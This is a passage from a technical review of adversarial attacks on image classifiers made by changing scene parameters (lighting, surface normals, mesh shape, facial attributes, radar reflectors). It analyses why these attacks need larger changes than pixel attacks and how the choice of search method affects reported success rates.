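The ratio $m/d$ appears in the condition because an attacker restricted to a small subspace has to travel further to reach the boundary. Over a distance $t$, a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ departs from a flat one by about $\kappa t^2/2$. If $t$ is $\lVert r^* \rVert \sqrt{d/m}$, the departure is $\kappa \lVert r^* \rVert^2 d/(2m)$, which is small compared with $\lVert r^* \rVert$ only if $\kappa \lVert r^* \rVert$ is well below $m/d$. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, the radius of curvature has to be roughly 500 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary bends more than this, it could be nearer or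 further away than the theorem predicts, depending on which way it bends.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the square-root law on 1,000 images for each of four networks, drawing a new random subspace for each image. At $m = d/100$, the average increase was between 10.4 and 11 times, close to the predicted 10. They also tried a non-random subspace made of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many sizes and positions. Its $d/m$ was about 228, for which the law predicts a factor of about 15. A mixture of these words made a network classify an image as a pineapple, although the attacked image looked the same as the original.

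### From the size of a change to a success rate

Needing a larger change to fool a model doesn't lower an attack's success rate if that change is still within the attacker's limit. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured the success rate directly for attacks on a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the ResNet-34 that Zeng and colleagues attacked. They let the attacker change only a random selection of the colour values in each of 10,000 photographs. The success rate fell sharply only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the values.

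They found that a smaller selection has the same effect as a smaller budget. With a limit $\epsilon$ on the Euclidean length of the change, the success rate depends only on $\epsilon\sqrt{m/d}$, the same square root as before. With a cap $\epsilon$ on each colour value, it depends on $\epsilon\, m/d$, so it falls much faster as $m$ shrinks. This is because many tiny effects add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, and an attacker who can no longer change 99% of the colour values loses about 99% of the total effect.

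Zeng and colleagues imposed a cap of this second kind, but the harsher law probably doesn't apply to lighting. It applies when an attacker can't change most pixels and can't compensate by changing the rest more. A lamp reaches every surface that faces it, so a lighting attack can spread small changes over the object. The square-root law is probably more accurate for lighting, and it is also the right one for comparing values of $p$.

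In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the attack on normals failed on more than a tenth of the images. A shortage of dimensions is a poor explanation for those failures, because an attacker who controls two numbers at every pixel has up to two-thirds of all the dimensions. That is far above the 10% threshold, so the attack should succeed almost as often as a pixel attack.

### How few image changes distant light can make

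The environment map that Zeng and colleagues used has 8,192 entries, but nearly all of them are redundant on a matte surface, because each point reflects a blend of the light from an entire hemisphere. Moving a small bright patch slightly across the panorama barely changes any of these blends. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan showed in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* that nine numbers describe the light falling on such surfaces with an average error of 1%. Basri and Jacobs similarly showed in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2003) that images of a convex, perfectly matte ("Lambertian") object under all possible distant lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional space.

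The result needs all three conditions. If the light is distant, every point on the object has the same panorama around it. If the object is convex, no part of it shades another or reflects light onto it. The light that reaches a point then depends only on which way the surface faces. In a companion analysis, Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan show that this light is a *convolution*, or moving average, of the panorama. Light from each direction is weighted by the cosine of its angle to the surface normal, and light from behind the surface has zero weight.

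Spherical harmonics, the smooth patterns that Liu and colleagues use to describe lighting, make the effect of this averaging easy to calculate. The patterns come in orders $l = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, with $2l+1$ patterns in each order and finer detail as $l$ rises. Order 0 is uniform light. The three patterns of order 1 are brighter on one side than on the other, along each of three axes, and the five of order 2 vary a little faster. The averaging multiplies each pattern by a number $A_l$ and doesn't mix it with the others. The column of the Jacobian for pattern $j$ of order $l$ is therefore

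$$J_{l,j} = \rho\, A_l\, Y_{l,j}(n),$$

where $\rho$ is the albedo at each pixel and $Y_{l,j}(n)$ is the value of the pattern in the direction of the surface normal $n$. It is a picture of the object, paint included, lit by that one pattern.

The formula that Liu and colleagues give, part of which they take from Basri and Jacobs, leads to these values:

| Order $l$ | Number of patterns | $A_l$ | Strength relative to uniform light |
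|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\pi$ | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | $2\pi/3$ | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | $\pi/4$ | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | $-\pi/24$ | 4% |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 13 | $\pi/64$ | 2% |

The first three orders contain $1 + 3 + 5 = 9$ patterns, and the higher orders barely affect the image. Liu and colleagues give their attacker 49 coefficients per colour channel, which cover orders 0 to 6. On their matte surfaces, the 18 coefficients of orders 3 and 5 have no effect on the image, and the 22 coefficients of orders 4 and 6 have very little.

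A single picture may offer fewer than nine independent changes, because the nine patterns are fully distinct only over a complete sphere of directions and a camera sees only the normals that face it. *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability in images* (2002) shows that the main ways lighting changes a single image are mixtures of the nine patterns, and that the relative importance of these mixtures depends on the object's shape. It includes results for a sphere and a human face. A plain box shows the camera at most three faces, and distant light falls evenly on each, so the attacker can adjust at most three brightness levels in each colour channel.

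Real lighting can be even more restricted. Liu and colleagues also tried attacks using a daylight model with three parameters, two for the sun's position and one for haze. They found adversarial skies, but these were harder to produce, which they attribute to the small number of parameters.

### The factors for one image size

The images that Zeng and colleagues attacked measure 448 by 448 pixels, so each has $d = 448 \times 448 \times 3 = 602{,}112$ values. Normals have two numbers per pixel, so changing them can move the image in at most $m = 401{,}408$ independent directions. Lighting has nine dimensions in each of three colour channels, so $m = 27$. If the reachable changes were random subspaces of these sizes, a successful attack would have to change the image about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as much as a pixel attack, which is about 1.2 times for normals and 149 times for lighting.

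Different assumptions about the scene give different factors:

| What the attacker controls | Independent directions $m$ | $\sqrt{d/m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value | 602,112 | 1 |
| Normals, two effective numbers per pixel | 401,408 | 1.2 |
| Normals, one effective number per pixel | 200,704 | 1.7 |
| Light map, if all 8,192 entries had independent effects | 8,192 | 8.6 |
| Distant coloured light on a matte convex object | 27 | 149 |
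| Distant white light on a matte convex object | 9 | 259 |
| Daylight with three parameters | 3 | 448 |

Zeng and colleagues describe their light map as storing one intensity for each direction. If that intensity applies to all three colours, the attacker can't tint the light, and changing the light on matte surfaces can alter the image in only 9 dimensions, instead of the 27 possible with coloured light.

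Rendering also limits what an attacker can do by changing the normals. Under white light, tilting a matte surface makes its pixel lighter or darker but can't change the ratio of red to green to blue, which the albedo fixes. The normal's two angles therefore control only brightness, so the attacker has one effective direction per pixel instead of two. The factor rises from 1.2 to $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7.

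The figure of 149 is approximate because a random subspace with so few dimensions may happen to align well or badly with the gradient. For a linear classifier with two labels, the constants in the theorem give a range of about 109 to 246 with 90% probability. Covering all 55 ShapeNet categories with the same probability widens the range to roughly 94 to 319.

The condition on curvature is a bigger problem. The decision boundary's radius of curvature has to be only about 7.5 times the distance from the image to the boundary for normals, but about 300,000 times that distance for 27 lighting dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues measured average increases only down to $m/d = 1/100$, while the lighting ratio, 27/602,112, is about 1/22,000. They show one successful attack with $m = 10$, on a photograph of a cauliflower that a network then classified as an artichoke, but one image isn't enough to establish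 the average. The figure of 149 for lighting is therefore an extrapolation that assumes a flat boundary.

### Why the measured ratios are different

On ResNet-34, the average $p$ was about 1.8 times as large for the normals attack as for the pixel attack, and about 5.7 times as large for the lighting attack. The theory predicts the correct order, but it underestimates the ratio for normals and overestimates the ratio for lighting by a factor of 26.

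The discrepancy for normals is small and has plausible explanations. One effective direction per pixel would already give a ratio of 1.7. The pixel attacker can also change the background, which changes to the object's normals can't affect. If the object fills half the picture, this halves the number of available directions and raises the ratio by another factor of $\sqrt{2}$, although the network's gradient is probably stronger on the object than on the background. The ratio for normals was higher, at 3.2, on the CLEVR scenes, where several small solids stand on a broad floor. The larger background could explain this, but so could a worse search.

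These adjustments are too small to explain the discrepancy for lighting. The most interesting explanation is that lighting tends to change features the network uses. It produces smooth shading that follows an object's form, and a network may well rely on shading to recognise that form. If so, the network's gradient has a larger component along the lighting directions than it would by chance. A ratio of 5.7 would require those directions to contain about 3% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 0.0045% for a random 27-dimensional subspace.

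Such concentration is possible. Dohmatob and colleagues compute the gradient's direction at many images and look for the few directions these gradients share. If the leading $k$ directions account for a large share of the total, a subspace of dimension $k$ can fool the classifier on most images even when $k$ is a tiny fraction of $d$. The extreme example is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. Dohmatob and colleagues also point to attacks that succeed using only smooth, low-frequency changes, the kind that soft lighting makes on a rounded object.

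But networks can also learn to ignore lighting. Training on photographs taken in many kinds of light rewards a network for keeping its answer steady when the light changes, and that would push the gradient away from the lighting directions. For a matte object, measuring which tendency is stronger would take only one backward pass through the network to get $g$ and nine renderings to get the columns of $J$. Zeng and colleagues don't report this projection, and the results of Dohmatob and colleagues concern subspaces in general, not lighting.

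Shiny surfaces provide a second explanation, because the nine-dimensional result applies only to matte ones and the renderer in this experiment also handles glossy materials. *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network* presents this as its main advantage over earlier differentiable renderers. A polished surface reflects light from a narrow range of directions instead of averaging over a hemisphere, so changing one patch of the panorama moves or brightens a highlight at one place on the object. This gives the attacker many more independent ways to change the image, up to 8,192, the number of entries in the map. Even at that limit, the factor for a random subspace would be 8.6, still above 5.7, and few real objects are shiny enough to come near the limit. Concave objects also allow more image changes, because shadows can have sharp edges even on matte surfaces.

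The measured ratio may also be too low. The averages seem likely to leave out failed attacks. If so, the lighting figure probably comes from images with small margins or with gradients that happened to suit the available lighting. An image that needed 149 times the change of an average pixel attack would have a $p$ of about 760 thousandths, or some 112 levels in every colour value. The cap of 18 levels limited $p$ to 122 thousandths, only 24 times the pixel attack's average, so no successful attack could have reached a factor of 149. The pixel attack's coarse steps probably also inflated its own $p$, which lowers every ratio to it.

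However, missing failures can't explain the successes. If lighting behaved like a random 27-dimensional subspace, almost no attack would have worked within the cap, but between 14% and 49% did, depending on the network. Either the lighting directions matched the networks' gradients much better than chance, or highlights and shadows added many more directions, or both.

### Limits on the parameters themselves

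Counting dimensions treats every direction in the column space as equally easy to use. In practice, a scene parameter can change only so far, and its column may be faint. If each parameter can change by at most $\rho$, the largest drop in score that the attacker can produce, to a first approximation, is

$$\rho \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lvert J_k \cdot g \rvert ,$$

and the attack works only if this exceeds the margin $M$. A lighting pattern of order 4 adds a full dimension to the column space. But because only 4% of its strength reaches a matte surface, its coefficient has to change 24 times as much as that of uniform light to have a comparable effect on the image. Under a limit like the one that Liu and colleagues place on each lighting coefficient, such a pattern is nearly useless. There are physical limits as well. A lamp can't give off less than no light, so an attacker who wants to darken part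 of an object can remove only the light that is already there.

In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the step size and the limit of 120 steps similarly restricted the parameters. The pixel budget had little effect. On ResNet-34, the cap of 18 levels altered on average only 6.3 of the image's 200,704 pixels during an entire attack on normals, 1.6 during an attack on lighting and none during an attack on material. Most of the failed lighting attacks therefore ended while the cap still allowed larger changes almost everywhere in the image.

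The same algebra adds to the doubts about the search in their reverse test, which tried to rebuild a pixel attack from a scene. An arbitrary pixel pattern almost never lies exactly in the column space, so a perfect match was unlikely, but a partial match should have been easy. The best reachable approximation to a random pattern leaves a remainder 58% as long as the pattern if normals control two-thirds of the directions, and 82% as long if they control one-third. The background and the team's use of absolute differences instead of Euclidean length would change these percentages. Still, an effective search should have reduced the distance noticeably, and theirs left it mostly constant.

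## Too few parameters or too weak a search

The search in the reverse test stalled even though a partial match should have been within reach, and the same could happen in any attack on a scene. An attack can fail because no scene within the attacker's limits fools the network, or because such a scene exists and the optimiser missed it. A success rate counts both as failures, even though the network is still at risk in the second case, because a better optimiser could find the scene.

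### How to tell them apart

If any method finds a scene that fools the network within the same limits, the earlier attack failed because its search was too weak. Proving that no such scene exists is harder. An attacker with few parameters can try every combination on a fine grid, but with many parameters the proof needs a mathematical bound on how far any allowed change can move the network's score. Random trials give weaker evidence. If 300 random settings all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the allowed settings would work, but some successful ones could remain.

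Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran the cleanest test in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated and shifted flat images instead of 3D objects, so the attacker had only three numbers to choose: an angle of up to 30 degrees either way and two shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size. They searched the same ranges in three ways. The gradient search took 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range. The random search tried ten settings and kept the one on which the network did worst. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The table gives the remaining accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet).

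| Search method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search missed about two-thirds of the images for which the grid search found a successful attack. On the other two datasets, it missed more than 70%. Ten random guesses did better than 200 gradient steps every time. Those 200 steps are enough to cross each parameter's range twice, so the gradient search didn't fail for lack of steps.

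Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks and large flat regions. A gradient search stops at the nearest peak, or gets no useful direction in a flat region. In pixel attacks, different peaks tend to be about equally high, so it matters little which one the attacker reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the low peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few dimensions.

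Having few parameters can limit the image changes available to a scene attacker and make gradients a poor guide for finding them. It also makes an exhaustive search more practical, but trying five values for each of the 14 parameters in the Blender scenes would still take about 6.1 billion renderings per image.

A grid can also miss solutions that lie between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) checked for this with a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Most of the images that survived the grid search therefore probably had no adversarial rotation or shift within the limits.

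### Attacks that edit a face

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi et al., 2019) tests how much an attacker can do with a few meaningful parameters. The parameters are attributes of a face, such as age or the presence of eyeglasses, and a generative network replaces the renderer. The network takes a photograph and a list of attribute values and produces an edited photograph. Because the network is differentiable, the attacker can backpropagate gradients from the classifier to the attribute values.

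The target classifier labels celebrity photographs as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The team attacked 500 randomly chosen test images using two kinds of generator. A *Fader Network* learns to adjust chosen attributes while leaving the rest of the face alone. The team used networks that adjust one attribute, networks that adjust three at once, and cascades, in which each network edits the previous one's output. *AttGAN*, the second kind of generator, handles 13 attributes, of which the attacker could change five or six. The team compared each gradient search with the worst of ten random settings, as in the experiments on rotation. The figures are the classifier's accuracy after each attack.

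| Attributes the attacker can change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Cascade of eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Cascade of age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
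| AttGAN with five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN with the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With the Fader Networks, attacking three attributes instead of one made the attack much stronger. Joshi and colleagues say this when they present the results, but later write that single-attribute attacks are more powerful. The later statement is probably a slip, because they go on to argue that more degrees of freedom should make an attack more effective. The table mostly supports that argument, with exceptions among the cascades and AttGAN.

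These exceptions look like search failures. The first cascade includes nose shape, which lowered accuracy to 14% on its own, yet the cascade lowered it only to 18%. An attacker who left the other two attributes unchanged should do about as well as with nose shape alone, although each extra network also alters the picture slightly. The failure is clearer in the five-attribute AttGAN attack, where ten random guesses fooled the classifier on 67.2% of the images, while the gradient search fooled it on only 29.6%. The gradient search therefore missed an available solution on at least 37.6% of the images. Joshi and colleagues credit the sixth attribute with lowering accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4%, but random search had already lowered it to 32.8% with five attributes, so a shortage of parameters can't have been the main obstacle.

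Gradient-based search did far better than random guessing with every Fader Network, unlike in the experiments on rotation. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues report that Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, worked better than two other gradient-based optimisers.

### The same faces under pixel attacks

To compare their multi-attribute attacks with pixel attacks, Joshi and colleagues took the largest change that the multi-attribute attacks had made to any pixel value, 1.74, and used it as the limit for three pixel attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a longer optimisation, with a loss based on the gap between the true label's score and the highest score of any other label.

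| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% |
| Several facial attributes | 1.00% |
| One facial attribute | 14.01% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Rotations and shifts, by grid search | 41.00% |
| FGSM | 91.6% |

Rotations and shifts had their own limits, since a pixel limit doesn't suit them.

The best attribute attack came within one percentage point of the best pixel attack, but the limit on pixel changes was extremely loose. Joshi and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so their limit of 1.74 is 87% of the full range, or about 222 levels out of 255, compared with 18 levels in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. A pixel attacker with that much freedom could nearly replace the photograph, and the limit doesn't guarantee that a person would still give the original answer. The close result therefore doesn't show that changing a few semantic parameters works as well as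 changing pixels directly when the change must be small.

The weaker pixel attacks, PGD and FGSM, must have failed because of their search. Carlini-Wagner found an adversarial example for every image within the same limit, so one existed for the 26.2% of images on which PGD failed and the 91.6% on which FGSM failed. The multi-attribute attack's edited faces were also within the limit and fooled the classifier 99% of the time. FGSM probably did badly because a gradient describes only small changes, and its one step covered most of the range. Poor search can make an attack on pixels fail just as it can an attack on a scene, so a weak optimiser on either side makes a comparison less reliable.

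### More parameters, and more nonlinear ones

Facial attributes differ in kind as well as number, so the table can't isolate the effect of having more of them. Joshi and colleagues therefore built an artificial task with $d = 100$ pixels. They shrank ten digit images to 10 by 10 pixels and added random noise to make 500 samples. They then trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, which it did with 99.6% accuracy. The attacker could adjust $k$ numbers $\delta$, and $k$ ran up to 50. In the additive attack, the new image was

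$$\tilde{x} = x + U U^{\mathsf T} \delta,$$

where the $k$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the multiplicative attack it was

$$\tilde{x} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^{\mathsf T} x .$$

The additive attacker can add any amount of each direction, while the multiplicative attacker can only rescale the amount already present in the image, which is closer to what a generator does. A second version of each attack passed the result through a *rectifier*, which replaces negative values with zero.

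Both attacks grew stronger as $k$ increased. The additive attack was stronger than the multiplicative one at every $k$, and the rectifier weakened both. Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks tend to weaken as the transformation becomes more nonlinear. They call this somewhat surprising and leave the explanation to later work.

The rectifier could weaken an attack in two ways. It puts some images out of reach, because no output can have a negative pixel. It also makes the search harder, because a pixel held at zero has a zero gradient and gives the optimiser no direction. A search with random restarts would show how much each effect contributes. Renderers have similar cutoffs, for example when a surface turns away from a lamp or a pixel reaches full white, but results from a network of this size on 100 pixels don't show how much those cutoffs matter in a rendered scene.

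### A bound that holds for every search

Joshi and colleagues also prove a limit on additive attacks that holds however well the attacker searches. They assume two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, whose images scatter around the averages $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The classifier is linear and outputs the sign of $\hat{w}\cdot x$, where $\hat{w}$ has length 1. The attacker can change the image only along the $k$ directions $u_1, \ldots, u_k$, and no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

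The attacker's effect on the score is a sum of $k$ terms, one for each direction:

$$\hat{w}\cdot\Delta x = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\hat{w}\cdot u_j)(u_j\cdot \Delta x).$$

Let $a$ be the largest value of $\lvert\hat{w}\cdot u_j\rvert$, which measures how closely the classifier's gradient lines up with any one direction. Let $s$ be the largest sum of absolute entries in any $u_j$. Each term is then at most $a s \epsilon$, so the attacker can shift the score by at most $k a s \epsilon$. The score of a random image, counted as positive when it is correct, follows a bell curve with mean $\hat{w}\cdot\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An attack can succeed only if the score lies below the largest possible shift. The share of images $\beta$ on which any allowed change causes an error therefore satisfies

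$$\beta \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{w}\cdot\theta^* - k a s \epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that the average score $\hat{w}\cdot\theta^*$ is at least $k a s \epsilon$. If the average score is $4\sigma$ and the largest shift is $\sigma$, at most 1.1% of images are vulnerable. If a larger $k$ raises the shift to $3\sigma$, the bound loosens to 61%.

Joshi and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound for pixel attacks. They write that $\sqrt{d}$ in the earlier result becomes $\sqrt{k}$ in theirs, but their formula contains $k$. The formula also still depends on the number of pixels, because $s$ can be as large as $\sqrt{d}$ when a direction is spread evenly over the image. For random directions, a sharper calculation gives $\sqrt{k}$. By the square-root law, the part of $\hat{w}$ within the subspace has a length of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and a change of at most $\epsilon$ per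 pixel has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$. The largest shift is the product of these lengths, about $\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon$, compared with up to $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ for a pixel attacker.

A bound of this kind can prove that no solution exists, which no number of failed searches can do. But the proof covers only linear classifiers and additive changes, and Joshi and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't apply directly to deep networks.

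### The search in Blender

Zeng and colleagues remarked that a better optimiser might find more than the 14 and 6 successes in Blender, and weaknesses in their search support this. They estimated each derivative by changing a parameter by 0.0001 in each direction, and in general a step could update only a random subset of the parameters. If Blender rounded its images to 256 levels, as ordinary image files do, a colour change that small would be about a fortieth of a level. Most pixels then wouldn't change, and the estimated gradient would be noisy.

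The penalty on visible change also means that a scene that fooled the network could score worse than one that didn't, so even a perfect optimiser might return a scene that the network still classified correctly. A better test would set a hard limit on the image change and give several optimisers the same number of renderings. For one group of parameters, such as the three rotation angles, a grid search with 20 values per angle would take 8,000 renderings per image and would come close to settling whether any rotation fools the network.

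### Optimisers compared on the same parameters

The strongest recent evidence that the search method can decide whether an attack succeeds comes from simulated radar. *SAIPAS* (2025) attacks networks that identify military vehicles in radar images by placing four metal corner reflectors on and around the vehicle. Thirteen numbers describe the layout: three for each reflector (two for position and one for tilt), and one compass direction that sets which way all four face. Four optimisers searched these numbers with the same number of loss evaluations, about 2,400 each.

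| Search method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials | 35.0% |
| Particle swarm, in which candidates drift towards the best ones so far | 48.1% |
| Differential evolution, which builds new candidates from differences between old ones | 48.6% |
| Genetic algorithm, which recombines the best candidates | 63.6% |

The choice of optimiser changed the success rate by almost 29 points, so a researcher who had tried only Bayesian optimisation would have underestimated this attack by almost half. In a separate test with the tuned genetic algorithm, *SAIPAS* varied the number of free parameters. Optimising only the eight position coordinates gave a success rate of 59.8%, and freeing the other five parameters raised it to 69.1%. Freeing the compass direction alone added five points, while freeing the four tilts alone added 0.2, so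 freeing more parameters did not necessarily help more. Random layouts that still covered every direction succeeded only 7.4% of the time. The optimisers might rank differently with other settings, and results from radar images may not carry over to photographs.

The choice of optimiser doesn't always matter so much. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that scratches a camera's lens or cover so that headlights leave bright streaks in the image. The streaks mislead a network about a vehicle's distance. Four numbers are enough to describe two straight scratches. Three population-based searches, which evolve many candidates at once, performed about equally well, while a gradient-based method did worse despite using more evaluations. The objective isn't smooth, partly because the simulated streaks involve clipping and the detector's boxes can suddenly stop matching the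 target.

For textures, which give an attacker many more parameters, *ALLUDE* found little difference between optimisers. Its four optimisers succeeded in 41% to 57% of cases, but with only 86 scored configurations, chance could explain that spread. The optimiser accounted for about 2% of the statistical model's fit and the target object for 22%. All four optimisers used gradients, so the experiment couldn't reveal a weakness they shared. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) compared gradient-free optimisers on low-resolution changes to images. On one network, failure rates ranged only from 0.8% to 2.8%, but the average number of queries ranged from about 417 to 1,390. A poor optimiser mainly slows the attack when solutions are plentiful, but can miss them altogether when they are rare.

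Recent attacks with light use several gradient-free search methods. *When Lighting Deceives* uses CMA-ES, which samples settings from a normal distribution and then reshapes the distribution around the best ones. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm because its mix of positions, colours and angles is poorly suited to gradient methods. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) aims a spotlight at a robot's workspace and uses Bayesian optimisation because each trial takes considerable resources and gradients from the robot's model are unavailable. The radar results suggest that the choice of search method could change a reported success rate considerably.

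Better search might also help with the reverse test of finding a scene that reproduces a given picture. *Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (2026) addresses this problem for unattacked pictures. A generative model proposes likely scenes based on the picture, and CMA-ES refines them. With the same number of renderings, this combination escaped poor local solutions more reliably than the methods it was compared with.

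## Experiments in which scene changes succeed without a pixel budget

Even a perfect search can find only the scenes that the attacker's limits allow. Zeng and colleagues limited how much the image's pixel values could change, and most of their attacks on lighting and material failed. Other researchers limit the scene parameters instead, or set no hard limit and only penalise changes that would look odd. Under those rules, attacks on shape have succeeded nearly every time, and attacks on light have misled much newer networks. But none of these teams ran a pixel attack on the same images under a shared limit, so their success rates don't directly measure the gap between scene attacks and pixel attacks.

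### Moving the corners of a mesh

Xiao and colleagues altered 3D models of seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas, to fool DenseNet and Inception-v3, two classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. Each model had one plain colour, so the classifiers had to recognise it by its shape. For each class, the team took 72 random combinations of camera and lighting settings in which the network under attack labelled the unaltered object correctly. In each combination, they tried to make the network label the altered object as each of the other six classes, which comes to 3,024 targeted attacks per network. In one version of the attack, they moved the corners of the mesh, and in another they recoloured its faces.

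The attack on shape minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term falls as the network moves towards the target label. In the second, $\Delta v_i$ is how far and in which direction corner $i$ has moved, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. This term penalises roughness, not distance, so shifting the whole object sideways adds no penalty. Xiao and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ by a five-round binary search, with 1,000 optimisation steps per round. An attack could therefore take 5,000 steps, compared with 120 in the capped experiment, and had no hard limit on the change to either the mesh or the image.

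Changing shape produced the target label in every attack on DenseNet and in 99.8% of attacks on Inception-v3. Changing colour succeeded in 99.8% of attacks on DenseNet and in every attack on Inception-v3. The lowest success rate for the hardest target classes was 98.6%. Seven failures in 3,024 attacks would give an average of 99.8% and a worst case of 98.6%.

Without a hard limit, the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. The root-mean-square change in a mesh face's colour averaged 0.011 on DenseNet and 0.013 on Inception-v3, rising to 0.026 and 0.032 for the hardest targets. The pixel attacks of Zeng and colleagues had a $p$ of 0.005 to 0.006 on their two classifiers. These measures aren't equivalent, because the first averages over triangles, including those the camera can't see, and the second averages over pixels. The attacks on face colour also had to produce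 a chosen label, which is harder. Still, their average change is closer to that of the pixel attacks than to the 0.026 to 0.029 of the lighting attacks.

For shape, Xiao and colleagues report only the roughness of the movement, which doesn't reveal how much the image changed. They do show that the mesh moved most at sharply curved places near the camera, where a small shift tilts the surface and alters its shading considerably. The attack therefore works largely by changing the surface normals, as one of the capped attacks did. Here the normals belong to an actual mesh, which makes it less likely that the capped attack succeeded because of impossible objects. But the mesh may still be too finely detailed to manufacture. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, lists physical plausibility among the priorities for future research.

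To check that people still recognised the objects, Xiao and colleagues showed each adversarial image for two seconds and asked participants to choose between the true class and the attacker's target. The 49 participants gave 3,820 answers and chose the true class 99.29% of the time. This is good evidence that the objects remained recognisable, but weaker evidence for the team's claim that the changes are barely noticeable. Participants did not have to compare altered objects with the originals and could not answer that an object looked strange, so someone who saw a dented aeroplane would still choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle".

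The altered shapes worked less well when the camera or the renderer changed. When shapes were optimised over five views and tested from 20 new ones, the targeted attack succeeded in 67% of cases if the views spanned 15 degrees and in 28% if they spanned 60 degrees. Optimising over 15 views raised these rates to 79% and 48%.

The team also rendered the meshes with Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer that supplies no gradients, under the same camera and lighting. The networks mislabeled the meshes in about 60% of cases but hardly ever gave the label the attacker intended. The success rate depended strongly on the target class. On Inception-v3, it ranged from 32.1% for meshes aimed at "chair" to 83.3% for those aimed at "bicycle". Some of these errors may come from the change of renderer, because the selected scenes were guaranteed to be classified correctly only in the original one.

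Xiao and colleagues attacked a scene whose camera and lighting they didn't know. They estimated the camera from the object's outline and then the lights from its shading, and varied both estimates at random during the attack so that the result would tolerate errors in them. The attack caused a photorealistic rendering of an aeroplane to be labelled "hammerhead", as intended. A similar attack hid a chair from an object detector. Both are single demonstrations and give no success rate.

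These results show that an attacker can reach nearly any target even when the changes must pass through a renderer. A pixel attack with 5,000 steps and no cap on pixel changes would almost certainly reach 100% as well, so the results don't show that mesh attacks are as efficient as pixel attacks.

### Limits on light and shape

In their quantitative test, Liu and colleagues set hard limits on changes to the scene rather than on changes to the pixels. No lighting coefficient could change by more than 0.1, and no point on the surface could move by more than 0.002 along any axis. Within these limits, they compared adversarial changes with random ones, using 10,000 lights and 10,000 shapes. The adversarial changes fooled the classifier more often for both lighting and shape.

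The limit on lighting permits many changes that would exceed the pixel cap of 18 levels. In Liu and colleagues' formula for matte surfaces, raising the coefficient of uniform light by 0.1 brightens a white surface by about 0.089, or 23 levels out of 255. If the attacker also changes the three patterns that are brighter on one side, each by the full 0.1, a surface facing the right way can change by about 68 levels.

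Liu and colleagues report that their attacks normally take fewer than ten steps and a few seconds, compared with an average of 12 minutes for the method of Zeng and colleagues. A change of shape moved a ResNet-101's prediction from "banana", with 99% confidence, to "slug", with 91%. A change of lighting caused a T-shirt to be classified as a "miniskirt", but with only 28% confidence, compared with 21% for the correct answer.

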